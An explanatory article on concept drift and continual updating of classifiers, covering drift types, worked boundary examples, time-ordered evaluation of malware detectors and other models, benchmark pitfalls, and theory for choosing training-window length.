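# Concept Drift and Continual Model Updating: Keeping Classifiers Accurate as Data Change

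## What is concept drift, and why does it make a trained classifier wrong?

Concept drift is a change over time in the data a machine-learning model receives, especially in the relation between inputs and their correct answers. Developers usually train a model on past data and then keep it in use for months or years. A spam filter trained on last year's mail has to sort this year's, after spammers have changed their wording. A credit model trained when the economy was strong continues to score applicants in a recession. Such models make more mistakes than they used to, even though nothing inside them has broken.

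Most research on concept drift concerns classifiers, which are rules that take a description of a case (the input, X) and assign it to one of a set of categories (the label, Y). A learning algorithm builds the rule from labelled examples, which are past cases whose correct category is already known. In *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, Schlimmer and Granger (1986) gave their program STAGGER a toy table of 14 days, listing each day's outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and whether it was marked positive or negative. STAGGER's main rule, which fits 12 of the 14 days, was that a day is positive if the sky is overcast, or if humidity is normal and there is no wind. Modern classifiers can have billions of adjustable numbers instead of a readable rule, but they are also summaries of past cases. Most also compute a probability for each label, and the probability of the label they predict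 is their confidence.

Standard methods assume that the training data and the data in later use come from the same distribution, as Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama note in *An overview of concept drift applications*. Under that assumption, a developer can hold back some old examples, test the classifier on them, and expect about the same accuracy next year. If the distribution changes, the test shows only how accurate the classifier is on data like the old examples.

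Schlimmer and Granger doubted the assumption. They pointed out that after a volcanic eruption, combinations of features that used to predict rain may stop doing so, and that a fox has to revise its idea of a rabbit when the rabbit's coat changes colour with the season. They listed "concept drift" among the paper's key words and put it in the full title of a companion paper, *Beyond Incremental Processing* (1986). They also saw that drift is hard to detect. Even a valid weather rule sometimes fails, so a single failed prediction may be noise or the first sign that the rule no longer holds.

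Ten years later, Widmer and Kubat's *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1996) traced much drift to hidden context, which is information that often affects the right label but is missing from the input. For example, "mild weather" means different temperatures in Siberia and Central Africa. Kubat had earlier built a system to distribute work among computers, using only the lengths of the processor and disk queues as inputs. Whether a machine was overloaded also depended on the kind of jobs it was running, so when the mix of jobs changed, the same queue lengths called for a different answer. On this account, much drift comes from missing inputs, and a weather rule that includes the season should have less to relearn each spring.

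### What can change

For Schlimmer and Granger, a concept was a category that the program had to describe. The usual definition today is statistical. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines a concept as the joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability of every combination of input and label at a given time. This definition allows two cases with identical descriptions to have different labels, which a fixed list of inputs and their categories could not. For example, two loan applicants can look the same on paper, yet only one defaults. Concept drift occurs between times t and u when P_t(X,Y) ≠ P_u(X,Y).

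The joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) is how often each input turns up, and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is, given the input. If only P(X) changes, the change is called covariate shift. Different cases arrive, but the label for each input stays the same. If P(Y|X) changes, the change is called real drift, and the same input should now get a different label, or the old label has a different probability. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, illustrate the difference with a reader who is looking for a flat and wants a filter to pick out relevant property news. If a new editor changes the style of the articles, this is covariate shift, because articles about ordinary homes remain relevant. Real drift occurs when the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, because articles about holiday homes become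 relevant and the others stop being relevant, though the news itself is the same as before.

A change in class frequencies, P(Y), can alter the relation that the classifier learned, P(Y|X), even if the inputs typical of each class, P(X|Y), stay the same. This follows from Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y) / P(X). Suppose a certain phrase occurs in 20% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. When half of all mail is spam, a message with the phrase is spam with probability 0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 80%. If spam falls to a tenth of all mail, the probability drops to 31%, and the better guess for that message changes from spam to legitimate. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* that where classes overlap, new proportions can change which class is most common in a given region of the inputs.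 If the classes are well separated, the best label for each input stays the same.

Accuracy can also change when only the class frequencies change, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains. A filter that catches 90% of spam and passes 99% of legitimate mail is right 94.5% of the time when half the mail is spam, and 98.1% of the time when a tenth is.

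Many authors call a change in the inputs "virtual drift", but Gama and colleagues found several incompatible meanings of the phrase in use. Authors also classify similar examples differently. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, treat fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift, while Webb and colleagues use a new form of fraud to illustrate a change in P(Y|X). Either can be right, depending on the fraud. If the new fraud looks unlike anything that came before, the change is in the inputs. If it imitates ordinary purchases, inputs that used to be legitimate are now often fraudulent, so P(Y|X) has changed and the drift is called "real".

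### A boundary that moves

To see how such changes cause errors, suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the true label is positive above 0.5 and negative below. A classifier with its cut-off at 0.5 makes no mistakes. If the true boundary then moves to 0.6 and the model is frozen (not changed after deployment), it still labels everything above 0.5 as positive. This is now wrong for inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, which are a tenth of all cases, so the error rate rises from 0 to 10%.

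The old rule still holds for the other 90% of cases. Webb and colleagues call this subconcept drift, because P(Y|X) has changed in only part of the input space. The inputs are still spread evenly from 0 to 1, so nobody could notice the change without seeing true labels. The model's confidence wouldn't reveal it either, because the model computes confidence from the input alone, and neither the inputs nor the model has changed. Widmer and Kubat, drawing on earlier theoretical work by Helmbold and Long, describe the extent of a drift as the probability that the old and new concepts disagree on a random example. Here that probability is 0.1, which is also the new error rate of a model that was perfect before the drift.

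In general the error rate is an average over inputs, where f(x) is the label that the classifier gives to input x:

error = Σ P(x) · P(Y ≠ f(x) | x)

Real drift changes the classifier's chance of being wrong on a given input, while covariate shift changes P(x), how often each input occurs. The same move of the boundary would lower accuracy by 40 percentage points if 40% of cases lay between 0.5 and 0.6, and would have no effect on accuracy if none did.

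If the boundary returns to 0.5 and only the inputs change, so that all of them fall between 0.4 and 0.6, the perfect classifier still makes no errors. Its overall error rate is the average of its chance of error on each input, weighted by how often that input occurs. That chance is zero for every input, so changing the weights leaves the average at zero.

Few trained classifiers are perfect, though. Suppose the training set held hardly any examples just above 0.5 and the cut-off came out at 0.52. With evenly spread inputs the error rate is 2%, which might be mistaken for noise. If half of all cases later fall between 0.50 and 0.52, the error rate rises to 50%, even though no true label has changed. The model was always wrong in that strip, but few cases used to fall there. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, call this a zoom-in drift.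 They also describe an expansionary drift, in which cases arrive from a region that was absent from training. Suppose half of the inputs now fall evenly between 1 and 2, where the true label turns negative again above 1.5. Even a model with its cut-off at exactly 0.5 labels all of those cases positive, so it is wrong on a quarter of all inputs.

Ignoring a change in the inputs alone is safe only if the model was already right wherever the new cases fall, which its owner may not know. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) says such a change may need no handling, but *What Changed?* (2026) gives more useful advice. It recommends retraining for real drift, and reweighting the old examples or collecting new ones for a change in inputs, because retraining on such a change wastes labels and can make the model's confidence less reliable. For the cut-off at 0.52, a few dozen labelled examples from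 the strip would fix the rule, but reweighting would help only if the old training set had some examples there.

Statisticians who work with customer data have long called concept drift "population drift". In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, a complex decision tree outperforms a simple linear classifier at first, but its lead shrinks as the customers change. The linear classifier had already captured most of the separation between the classes, and the tree's extra detail fit a distribution that was becoming outdated.

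### How the change unfolds

Drift can be sudden, as when an engineer in a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently, or a pandemic changes what people buy within a week. In the boundary example, the error rate jumps from 0 to 10% between one case and the next.

Incremental drift passes through many intermediate concepts, as when a sensor slowly wears out. If the boundary moves steadily from 0.5 to 0.6 over a hundred days, the frozen model loses a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy a day. Gradual drift involves only two concepts, which alternate as the new one takes a growing share. Gama and colleagues again use the example of the property news reader, who turns to holiday homes but for some time keeps going back to the old interest.

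Halfway through either incremental or gradual drift, the frozen model errs on 5% of cases, so its error rate doesn't distinguish the two. In incremental drift, the boundary is then at 0.55, and a new model with its cut-off there would make no errors. In gradual drift, an input between 0.5 and 0.6 is positive half of the time and negative the other half, so no rule based only on the input can have an error rate below 5%, and retraining at that point gains nothing. Drift is harder still to handle when several concepts overlap at once. Some authors treat incremental drift as a sub-type of gradual drift, according to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022). Webb and colleagues use "gradual" for any change in small steps and "probabilistic" for drift that alternates between the old and new concepts.

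Drift is recurring when an old concept comes back, as happens with the seasons or when a person uses a phone app one way at home and another way at work. A model discarded in spring may be the right one again in winter, so Widmer and Kubat designed their programs to store old concept descriptions.

A blip is a concept that replaces the usual one very briefly. Webb and colleagues give the example of Cyber Monday, the day of online discounts after the American Thanksgiving, when a shop's sales are unlike those of almost any other day. A blip differs from an outlier, which is a single odd example. A system that adapts to Monday's customers will be wrong on Tuesday unless it can restore the earlier model.

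No method can keep a classifier accurate under every kind of drift. Widmer and Kubat cite an extreme case from learning theory in which the correct rule switches at random between "always positive" and "always negative" after every example, so past examples give no information about the next one. A model can be kept current only if change is limited, either in how far the concept moves or in how often.

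### What a maintainer can do

How soon a classifier's errors can be detected depends on when the true labels arrive. Deployed classifiers typically work on a data stream, in which examples arrive one after another, and each true label follows after some label delay. Žliobaitė and colleagues describe how this delay varies. The actual figure for a food sales forecast is available at the next time step, but the label for a credit model that predicts bankruptcy within a year takes a year to arrive. A mail program can ask its user whether a message was spam. In some applications, the true label is too costly to obtain or never becomes available. With a year's delay, the frozen model in the boundary example would get 10% of its predictions wrong for a year before the first evidence of those errors arrived.

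The maintainer can leave the model alone, which is sensible if the drift is brief or affects few cases, though the amount of accuracy that neglected models lose varies a great deal. An incremental update adjusts the existing model slightly after each new labelled example or small batch, so the cut-off moves from 0.5 towards 0.6 as the errors come in. Retraining fits a new model to a chosen set of past data, and if that set mixes examples from before and after the move, their labels contradict one another between 0.5 and 0.6. Webb and colleagues suggest refining the old model after a small sudden drift and starting afresh after a large one. Where labels are scarce, the maintainer can pay people to label selected new cases, and a handful between 0.5 and 0.6 help more than hundreds from elsewhere. The model's own confident predictions are the cheapest source of labels, but in this example the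 unchanged model would label every case between 0.5 and 0.6 positive, and training on those labels would leave the cut-off at 0.5.

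## How much accuracy do classifiers lose as they age?

Some frozen classifiers lose half their score within three years, while others lose very little, though researchers have tested those only over shorter periods. The measured loss also depends on the test design. The standard test in machine learning shuffles the available examples, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. Both sets contain examples from every period, so the test set has no data newer than the training set, and the test can't measure ageing.

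### Testing in order of time

Shuffling is especially misleading for malware, because malicious programs come in families of closely related variants. If a family first appeared in 2018, a random split puts some of its members in the training set, and the classifier then recognises the others in the test set. A detector trained in 2014 and never updated would not have seen any of them in training. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that this leak of future data, along with an unrealistic share of malware in test sets, had inflated published scores of up to 0.99. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware.

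Those scores are F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of malware that the detector catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are correct):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Plain accuracy would be a poor guide here, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 90% of the apps.

In the shuffled test, Drebin, a linear classifier that looks at features such as the permissions an app requests, scored 0.85. Trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 to 2018, it scored 0.47. Leaked data may not explain the whole gap, because each shuffled run trained on about 233,000 apps and the time-ordered run on only about 58,000.

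Kan and colleagues set three rules for a fair test. All training examples must be older than all test examples. In each test period, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by system functions that didn't exist when the malware was written. The share of malware in the test set must also match the share in real use. A version of Drebin trained on 90% malware scored 0.39 on later apps when 10% of them were malware, and 0.80 when 90% were. The second score was higher because that test set had far fewer harmless apps that could set off a false alarm.

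To follow the decline, they compute F1 separately for each month after training and take the area under the resulting curve, called the area under time or AUT. For N months with scores P₁ to P_N,

AUT = 1/(N−1) · Σ (P_k + P_{k+1}) / 2, summed over k = 1 to N−1

A detector that is perfect every month has an AUT of 1. Monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an AUT of 0.6, and so do the same scores in reverse order, so a single AUT doesn't show whether a detector declined or improved. Drebin's AUT was 0.50 over the whole 48 months, and 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39 in the four successive years.

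Researchers who work on data streams usually prefer prequential evaluation, in which the model predicts each example in order of arrival before training on it. A frozen model skips the training step. This method prevents future data from leaking in and tests the model on every example, but it normally assumes that true labels arrive immediately. It also uses the data in one fixed order, and Souza and colleagues warn that a single pass through data with only a few changes may not show how a model would handle other changes.

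Running averages can hide drift as well. If a model has been wrong on 15% of 40,000 examples and its error rate then doubles for the next 500, the average over the whole stream rises only to 15.2%. Scoring each period separately, as Kan and colleagues recommend, would show the jump.

### When labels repeat

A time-ordered test can still overstate a model's accuracy if neighbouring labels tend to be the same. The best-known case is Electricity, a dataset of 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market, where the task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. Souza and colleagues, who reviewed more than 150 papers, think Electricity is probably the most used dataset in stream classification.

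Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, tested a rule that ignores the inputs and repeats the last label. The rule was right 85.3% of the time, because the price has long runs of rises and falls. If the labels were independent, it would have been right about 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²), since 58% of the labels are falls. Of 17 accuracies that Žliobaitė collected from published papers, 11 were below 85.3%.

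Even a drift detector that fires at random can raise accuracy on such data. Suppose each alarm restarts a model that predicts the most common label since its last restart. If the model never restarts, it always predicts a fall and is right 58% of the time. If it restarts after every example, it becomes the last-label rule and scores 85%. Between those extremes, accuracy rises with the number of false alarms.

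Souza and colleagues found the same problem in two other popular datasets. On Forest Covertype, where the task is to identify the forest type of a patch of land, the last-label rule scored 95.1% and a simple classifier with a drift detector scored 88.0%. On Poker-hand, they scored 74.5% and 62.0%. Hands from a well-shuffled deck can't drift, and the last-label rule scores only 43% when that dataset is in its original order. The runs of equal labels come from a reordered copy that many researchers download, and nobody has explained the reordering.

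Albert Bifet and colleagues proposed a correction in 2013, called Kappa-Temporal. It compares a classifier's accuracy p with the accuracy of the last-label rule, p_last:

κ = (p − p_last) / (1 − p_last)

A classifier that does no better than repeating the last label scores zero on this measure. The classifier with a drift detector was 81.2% accurate on Electricity, which corresponds to a score of −0.28. Souza and colleagues think the measure eases the problem of unsuitable data without solving it. They add that it is poorly suited to evaluating methods that work without true labels, because the last-label rule always needs the previous true label.

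Researchers still use the Electricity dataset. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports an error rate on it that settles around 14.6% and suggests that the model's ability to adapt may be the reason, but repeating the last label gives an error rate of 14.7%. *AIBL* (2026) is more cautious and gives no recovery times after drift for this dataset, because the data don't mark where drifts occur.

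### Android malware since 2013

The decline is well documented for malware classifiers. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained four common types of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each of those years to test the models on data from the same period. LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, had an F1 of 97.5% on those months, 59.5% on 2016–2017 and 47.2% on 2018–2025.

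Nearly all of the loss came from missed malware. LightGBM missed 1.7% of malicious apps in the held-back months, 50.5% in 2016–2017 and 64.1% after that, while false alarms fell from 2.7% to 1.3% of harmless apps. Haque and colleagues think harmless apps change less than malware. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) likewise found in *ADAPT* that models on two other Android datasets gave the correct label a lower probability for malware than for harmless apps.

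Yearly scores on LAMDA dropped sharply from 2016 to 2017, were better from 2019 to 2022, and dropped sharply again from 2023 to 2024. The dataset was meant to have equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, but malware was scarce in 2017 and from 2023 onwards, which lowers F1 even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. This effect is probably small. At the average rates of missed malware and false alarms for 2018–2025, F1 would be about 52% if half the apps were malware and 49% if a tenth were.

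Newer apps give similar results. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, trained classifiers on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from 2022 and 2023. Without any updates, the best conventional classifier using 10,000 Drebin-style features had an AUT of 0.64. That is close to what Kan and colleagues measured over the first two years for Drebin (0.61) and for DeepDrebin, a neural network with the same inputs (0.64). With a compact set of 379 features, the best conventional classifier had an AUT of only 0.34, though it isn't possible to tell from AUT alone how much of that deficit was there from the start.

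Even for Android malware, results vary widely between datasets. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) reports that one detector, which keeps receiving new labels from analysts, has an F1 of 92.4% on a seven-year dataset and 43% on LAMDA.

Other kinds of malware seem to change more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained a model on Windows programs from the first three months of 2017 and got an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Most of the decline came at the start of 2018, and the dataset's creators had deliberately included more elusive malware in that year's data. A detector for malicious PDF files kept an AUT of 0.97 for ten weeks with no sign of a downward trend, though ten weeks may be too short for one to appear.

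### Photographs, patients and headlines

Outside security, *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared classifiers' scores on unseen examples from the training years with their scores on later years. The scores below are accuracies, except for predictions of death in hospital, which are scored by ROC-AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so random guessing would score 50%.

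| Task | Years covered | Training years (%) | Later years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's gender from a yearbook photo | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from a satellite image | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital (ROC-AUC) | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| News category from a headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
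| Subject of a research preprint from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The average loss is about 11 percentage points, but this is not an estimate for classifiers in general. Yao and colleagues chose these datasets because performance on them fell gradually.

They left out a weather task, which was to classify places by level of precipitation. A model trained on October to April scored 46.1% on the following May to August, and one trained on a mixture of all months scored 47.6%, so age made hardly any difference. They also left out a task on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, because the decline was too sudden. A model scored 0.72 on that task when trained on a mixture of years, but 0.36 when trained on earlier years and tested on later ones.

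A random split, which mixes periods in the training data, is also a useful control for checking whether drift caused a fall in accuracy, though it can't predict how a model will age. Souza and colleagues point out that falling accuracy doesn't prove drift, since a model may generalise poorly or the later data may be noisy. If later examples were just harder, a model trained on a mixture of periods would do badly on them too. Yao and colleagues ran this check on their six tasks and concluded that the change in distribution caused the drop.

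DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on a large body of general text, still lost 9 and 8 points of accuracy on the two text tasks.

*Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* (2026) describes language models trained to find neck fractures in radiology reports from 2017 and tested on reports from 2018 to 2022. Over those years, the patients' ages, the share with fractures, and the length and vocabulary of the reports all changed measurably. Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, had an average F1 of 0.87 across 90-day windows, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The smaller Gemma-3-1B averaged 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Training that also used the "impression", the radiologist's summary of the findings, raised the averages to 0.89 and 0.75.

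The larger model thus stayed fairly accurate for five years while its inputs shifted. But an average over windows doesn't show whether scores fell over time, so this is better evidence that the model remained usable than that it didn't age.

### Forecasting models

The broadest survey of ageing covers models that predict a number instead of a category. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets and ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one they picked a random date t₀, trained on the year before it, and measured the mean squared error (MSE) immediately and again on data from dT days later. The ratio of the two is the relative error:

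E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A value of 2 means that the error has doubled. Of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, 91% got worse with age.

That percentage is weak evidence about classifiers. The 32 datasets cover flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four clinics of one hospital, and temperature and humidity in Basel, so they are far from 32 independent tests. Squared error also has no upper limit, whereas a classifier's error rate can't exceed 100%. If a stock doubles in price, a random forest can't match the increase, because it never predicts a value above the highest one in its training data.

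Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for about a year and then failed abruptly. In a third group, the median error hardly changed but the spread of errors grew, so a user who watched only the median would have missed the problem. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after about a year, while ridge regression, a simple linear method, stayed accurate. The errors of some hospital and weather models were almost unchanged after several years, despite a downward drift in the patient data and strong seasonal swings in the weather.

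A frozen model's expected error depends only on the model and on P(X,Y), so it can't change unless that distribution does. Strictly speaking, then, ageing can't be a separate phenomenon from drift, although Vela and colleagues conclude that it is. They excluded datasets with abrupt jumps in the quantity to be predicted, but the relation between inputs and outcome could still have changed in the rest. Their results are better evidence for the narrower claim that visible drift in the data is a poor guide to which model will fail.

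### Ranking, cut-offs and confidence

A detector can miss more malware as it ages because it no longer ranks malicious apps above harmless ones. It can also rank them as well as before but give all of them lower scores, so more malware falls below the alarm threshold. ROC-AUC measures only the ranking, so it can help distinguish these two causes, at least roughly.

In the LAMDA study, Haque and colleagues also trained LightGBM on 2012 data from API Graph, an older Android dataset. Its F1 fell from 86% on 2013 to 68% on 2015–2018, but its ROC-AUC fell only from 98.9% to 95.7%. The model still ranked a random malicious app above a random harmless one about 96% of the time, even though it missed 45% of the malware at its usual cut-off. A lower cut-off would have caught more malware but also raised more false alarms. On LAMDA itself, ROC-AUC fell much further, from 99.6% to 74% on 2016–2017 and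 78% on the later years, and changing the cut-off cannot correct that loss in ranking.

When malware is rare, a few harmless apps near the top of the list barely affect ROC-AUC. The area under the precision-recall curve is more sensitive to them, and on API Graph it fell from 95.2% to 81.7%. So even there, some of the accuracy loss came from worse ranking.

Calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can also fail while the ranking stays intact. If a model halved all its malware probabilities, every app would keep its rank and ROC-AUC wouldn't change, but an app's probability could drop from 80% to 40%, below a 50% cut-off. A change in class frequencies can ruin calibration in a similar way. If spam becomes rarer, a frozen filter's probabilities for messages with a typical spam phrase are too high, but those messages are still more likely to be spam than messages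 without the phrase.

The API Graph results are consistent with a downward shift in the model's scores, but neither F1 nor ROC-AUC measures calibration. Measuring it requires comparing the probabilities the model gave in each period with how often it was right. A few labelled examples may be enough to correct shifted scores by moving the cut-off or rescaling the probabilities, but a model that has lost its ranking ability has to be retrained.

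### Fast at first, then uneven

Much of a large decline tends to come early. Drebin's yearly AUT fell by 0.21 between the first and second years and by 0.12 between the second and third, then levelled off. On LAMDA, LightGBM had lost 38 points of F1 by 2016–2017, and its average over the next eight years was only 12 points lower. The headline and preprint classifiers in Yao and colleagues' study also did best on the earliest test years.

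None of these models declined smoothly, though. The yearbook classifier was more accurate on photos from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, although the later photos were further from its training data. The errors of some of the forecasting models rose and fell every 365 days. In Vela and colleagues' weather data, a neural network trained on only three months had a stronger yearly cycle of error, with higher peaks, than one trained on a full year, presumably because it had never seen the other seasons.

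A single check on an old model is unreliable because the model's performance can recover for a while and then fall again. Kan and colleagues computed Drebin's AUT for each quarter. It was 0.75 in the first three months after training, 0.31 in months 25 to 27, back up to 0.55 in months 43 to 45, and 0.14 in the three months after that.

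## How much old data should a model keep?

Anyone retraining a classifier has to decide how far back the training data should go. Going further back provides more examples, which make it easier to tell real patterns from chance ones. But if the concept has changed, the labels on older examples may no longer be correct.

Suppose the boundary in the earlier example jumps from 0.5 to 0.6, and the learning algorithm picks the cut-off with the fewest errors on its training set. Between 0.5 and 0.6 the old examples are positive and the new ones negative, so the cut-off stays at 0.5 until the new examples outnumber the old. A model trained on its whole history, with 10,000 examples from before the jump, switches after about 10,000 new ones. A model trained on only the latest 500 examples switches after about 250. One trained on the latest 20 switches after about ten, but 20 evenly spread inputs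 lie about 0.05 apart, so its cut-off would often miss the true boundary by a few hundredths, even long after the jump.

### The best window

When drift is steady, a short calculation gives the best compromise. Let n be the number of recent examples in the window. Let d be the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a model is: the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. A rule of the form "positive above the cut-off" has d = 1, because no cut-off can make the lower of two inputs positive and the higher one negative. Finally, let Δ be the most that any rule's error rate can change between one example and the next. The excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best available rule for the current concept, is then of order

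√(d/n) + nΔ

The term √(d/n) is the sampling error, which halves when the window becomes four times as long. The term nΔ is the drift error. The oldest example in the window is about n steps old, and the concept may have moved by Δ at each step. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best window:

−½ · √d · n^(−3/2) + Δ = 0, so n = (d / (4Δ²))^(1/3)

At this length the sampling error is twice the drift error, so their total is 3nΔ, or about 1.9 · (dΔ)^(1/3). The excess error is therefore of order (dΔ)^(1/3).

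If d = 10 and the boundary moves by 0.1 over 1,000 examples (Δ = 0.0001), the best window is about 630 examples. The sampling error is then 12.6% and the drift error is 6.3%, for a total of 18.9%. If the drift is eight times faster, the best window is a quarter as long, about 158 examples, and the total error doubles to 37.8%. Making the model eight times as complex also doubles the total error, because a more complex model needs a longer window, which includes older data.

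Moderate mistakes in the window length add little error. A window half the best length raises the total error from 19% to 21%, and one twice the best length raises it to 22%. A window ten times too short raises it to 40%, and one ten times too long raises it to 67%.

These percentages show how the best window scales, but they are not forecasts, because they come from a worst-case bound and the formula omits constants. If the sampling error were 10 · √(d/n), the best window would be 4.6 times as long. In practice, Δ is also unknown.

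If labels arrive L examples late, every example in the window is L steps older, which adds LΔ to the drift error. The best window length stays the same because this added term doesn't depend on n. With Δ = 0.0001, a delay of 1,000 examples adds as much as 10 percentage points to the error.

### How much drift a learner can tolerate

The same calculation can be reversed to find how fast a concept may move if the excess error is to stay below some level ε. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, solved this problem under favourable assumptions. The inputs always come from the same distribution, the labels contain no noise, and the model's rules can always represent the true concept exactly. The drift rate Δ is the largest share of inputs on which successive concepts may disagree. Their algorithm uses only the most recent examples and picks the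 rule that misclassifies the fewest of them. It tolerates a Δ of order ε²/d, up to a logarithmic factor. They proved that for linear boundaries no algorithm can tolerate drift faster than order ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power.

Without noise, the sampling error falls roughly as d/n instead of √(d/n). For the same d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, minimising d/n + nΔ gives a window of about 316 examples. The excess error is then about 6%, a third of the earlier figure.

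In *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, Barve and Long (1996) allowed the whole joint distribution P(X,Y) to change and compared the learner with the best rule available to it, even if that rule makes errors. They limited only the total variation distance between successive distributions, the largest change in the probability of any event. The tolerable drift is of order ε³/d, again up to a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can tolerate drift of a higher order. Halving the error therefore requires drift eight times slower, compared with four times slower in the noise-free case. The requirement is stricter with noise because averaging it out takes more examples, which have to come from further back.

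Total variation counts every change in the data, including changes that don't affect any rule the model could learn. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, replaced it with discrepancy, the largest difference between the two distributions in the expected loss of any rule the model could learn. The derivation above follows theirs, with the constants removed.

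Their analysis still assumes independent examples, which is wrong for streams such as Electricity, where neighbouring labels tend to be the same. Six hundred such examples hold less information than 600 independent ones, so the best window is probably longer. The analysis also assumes a fixed limit on drift per step, which fits sudden drift badly. After a single jump, the best training set is all the data since the jump, and it should keep growing until the next one.

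### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

Estimating Δ directly is often impossible, because a stream may supply only one example from each distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, avoid the problem by comparing windows of different sizes. Their algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window. At each step it compares every candidate rule's error rate on the latest r examples with its error rate on the latest 2r, and finds the largest difference. If sampling error could explain that difference, the algorithm accepts the longer window and continues; otherwise it stops at r.

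The method flips the labels of the newer half of the 2r examples and trains a single classifier on both halves, which avoids checking the rules one by one. If the concept is unchanged, a rule that fits the older half will be wrong on the flipped half, so no rule does much better than chance overall. A rule that fits both halves is evidence of drift.

Mazzetto and Upfal proved that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best guarantee available to someone who knew the drift, but the constants are large. Even if the constant hidden in the sampling error is 1, the algorithm stops only if the gap exceeds a threshold of at least 4 · √(d/r). The gap can never exceed ½, since the two windows share half their examples. With d = 10, the threshold is above ½ for every r up to 512, so given enough data the algorithm would never choose a window shorter than 1,024, however large the drift.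 A practical version needs a lower threshold, and part of the proof would then no longer apply. Finding the best-fitting rule exactly is also too slow for many types of model.

The same idea is easier to apply when there is less to estimate. In *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023) used it to combine several error-prone labelling rules without any true labels. Their method infers each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree, and doubles the window while the agreement rates stay about the same. In one experiment, the method combined six detectors for visual attributes such as "spots" to classify each image as either "horse or sheep" or "giraffe or bobcat". The images came in five blocks of 4,000, and the combined share of horses and giraffes alternated between 90% and 10% from block to block.

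| Past data used to weight the votes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (plain majority vote) | 60.6 |
| Latest 16 images | 58.2 |
| Latest 128 | 59.9 |
| Latest 1,024 | 62.3 |
| Latest 4,096 | 59.3 |
| Everything | 55.5 |
| Adaptive window | 62.5 |

The adaptive window tied with the best fixed one, since the difference is within the margin of error. Its advantage is that it didn't require knowing in advance that 1,024 was a good choice, which nobody could have found out without true labels. Most of the wrong fixed windows were worse than using no history at all. The adaptive method reacts late because it needs enough new data to recognise each change.

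*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) estimates the sampling error from the data instead of using a worst-case figure, so the approach also works for category frequencies when the number of categories is unknown or changing.

In *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Huang and Wang (2023) compare trained models instead of all possible rules. They fit one model to each candidate window and test each long-window model on the data in every shorter window. A long window is acceptable if its model never does significantly worse on a shorter window's data than the model fitted to that window. They use the longest acceptable window, so the window stays long when a change in the data doesn't harm the model. They tested the method on nurse staffing with data on visits to New York emergency departments. Staffing based on data from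 more than six months back cost twice as much as staffing based on only the previous week's data, and the adaptive window cut costs by 3% to 64% compared with various alternatives. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) applies the same rule to financial risk.

Test data also become outdated. To estimate a model's current error, a maintainer has to choose between a few recent test cases and many older ones. In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) use an adaptive window for this estimate too. The drift detector ADWIN also adjusts the length of its window as data arrive.

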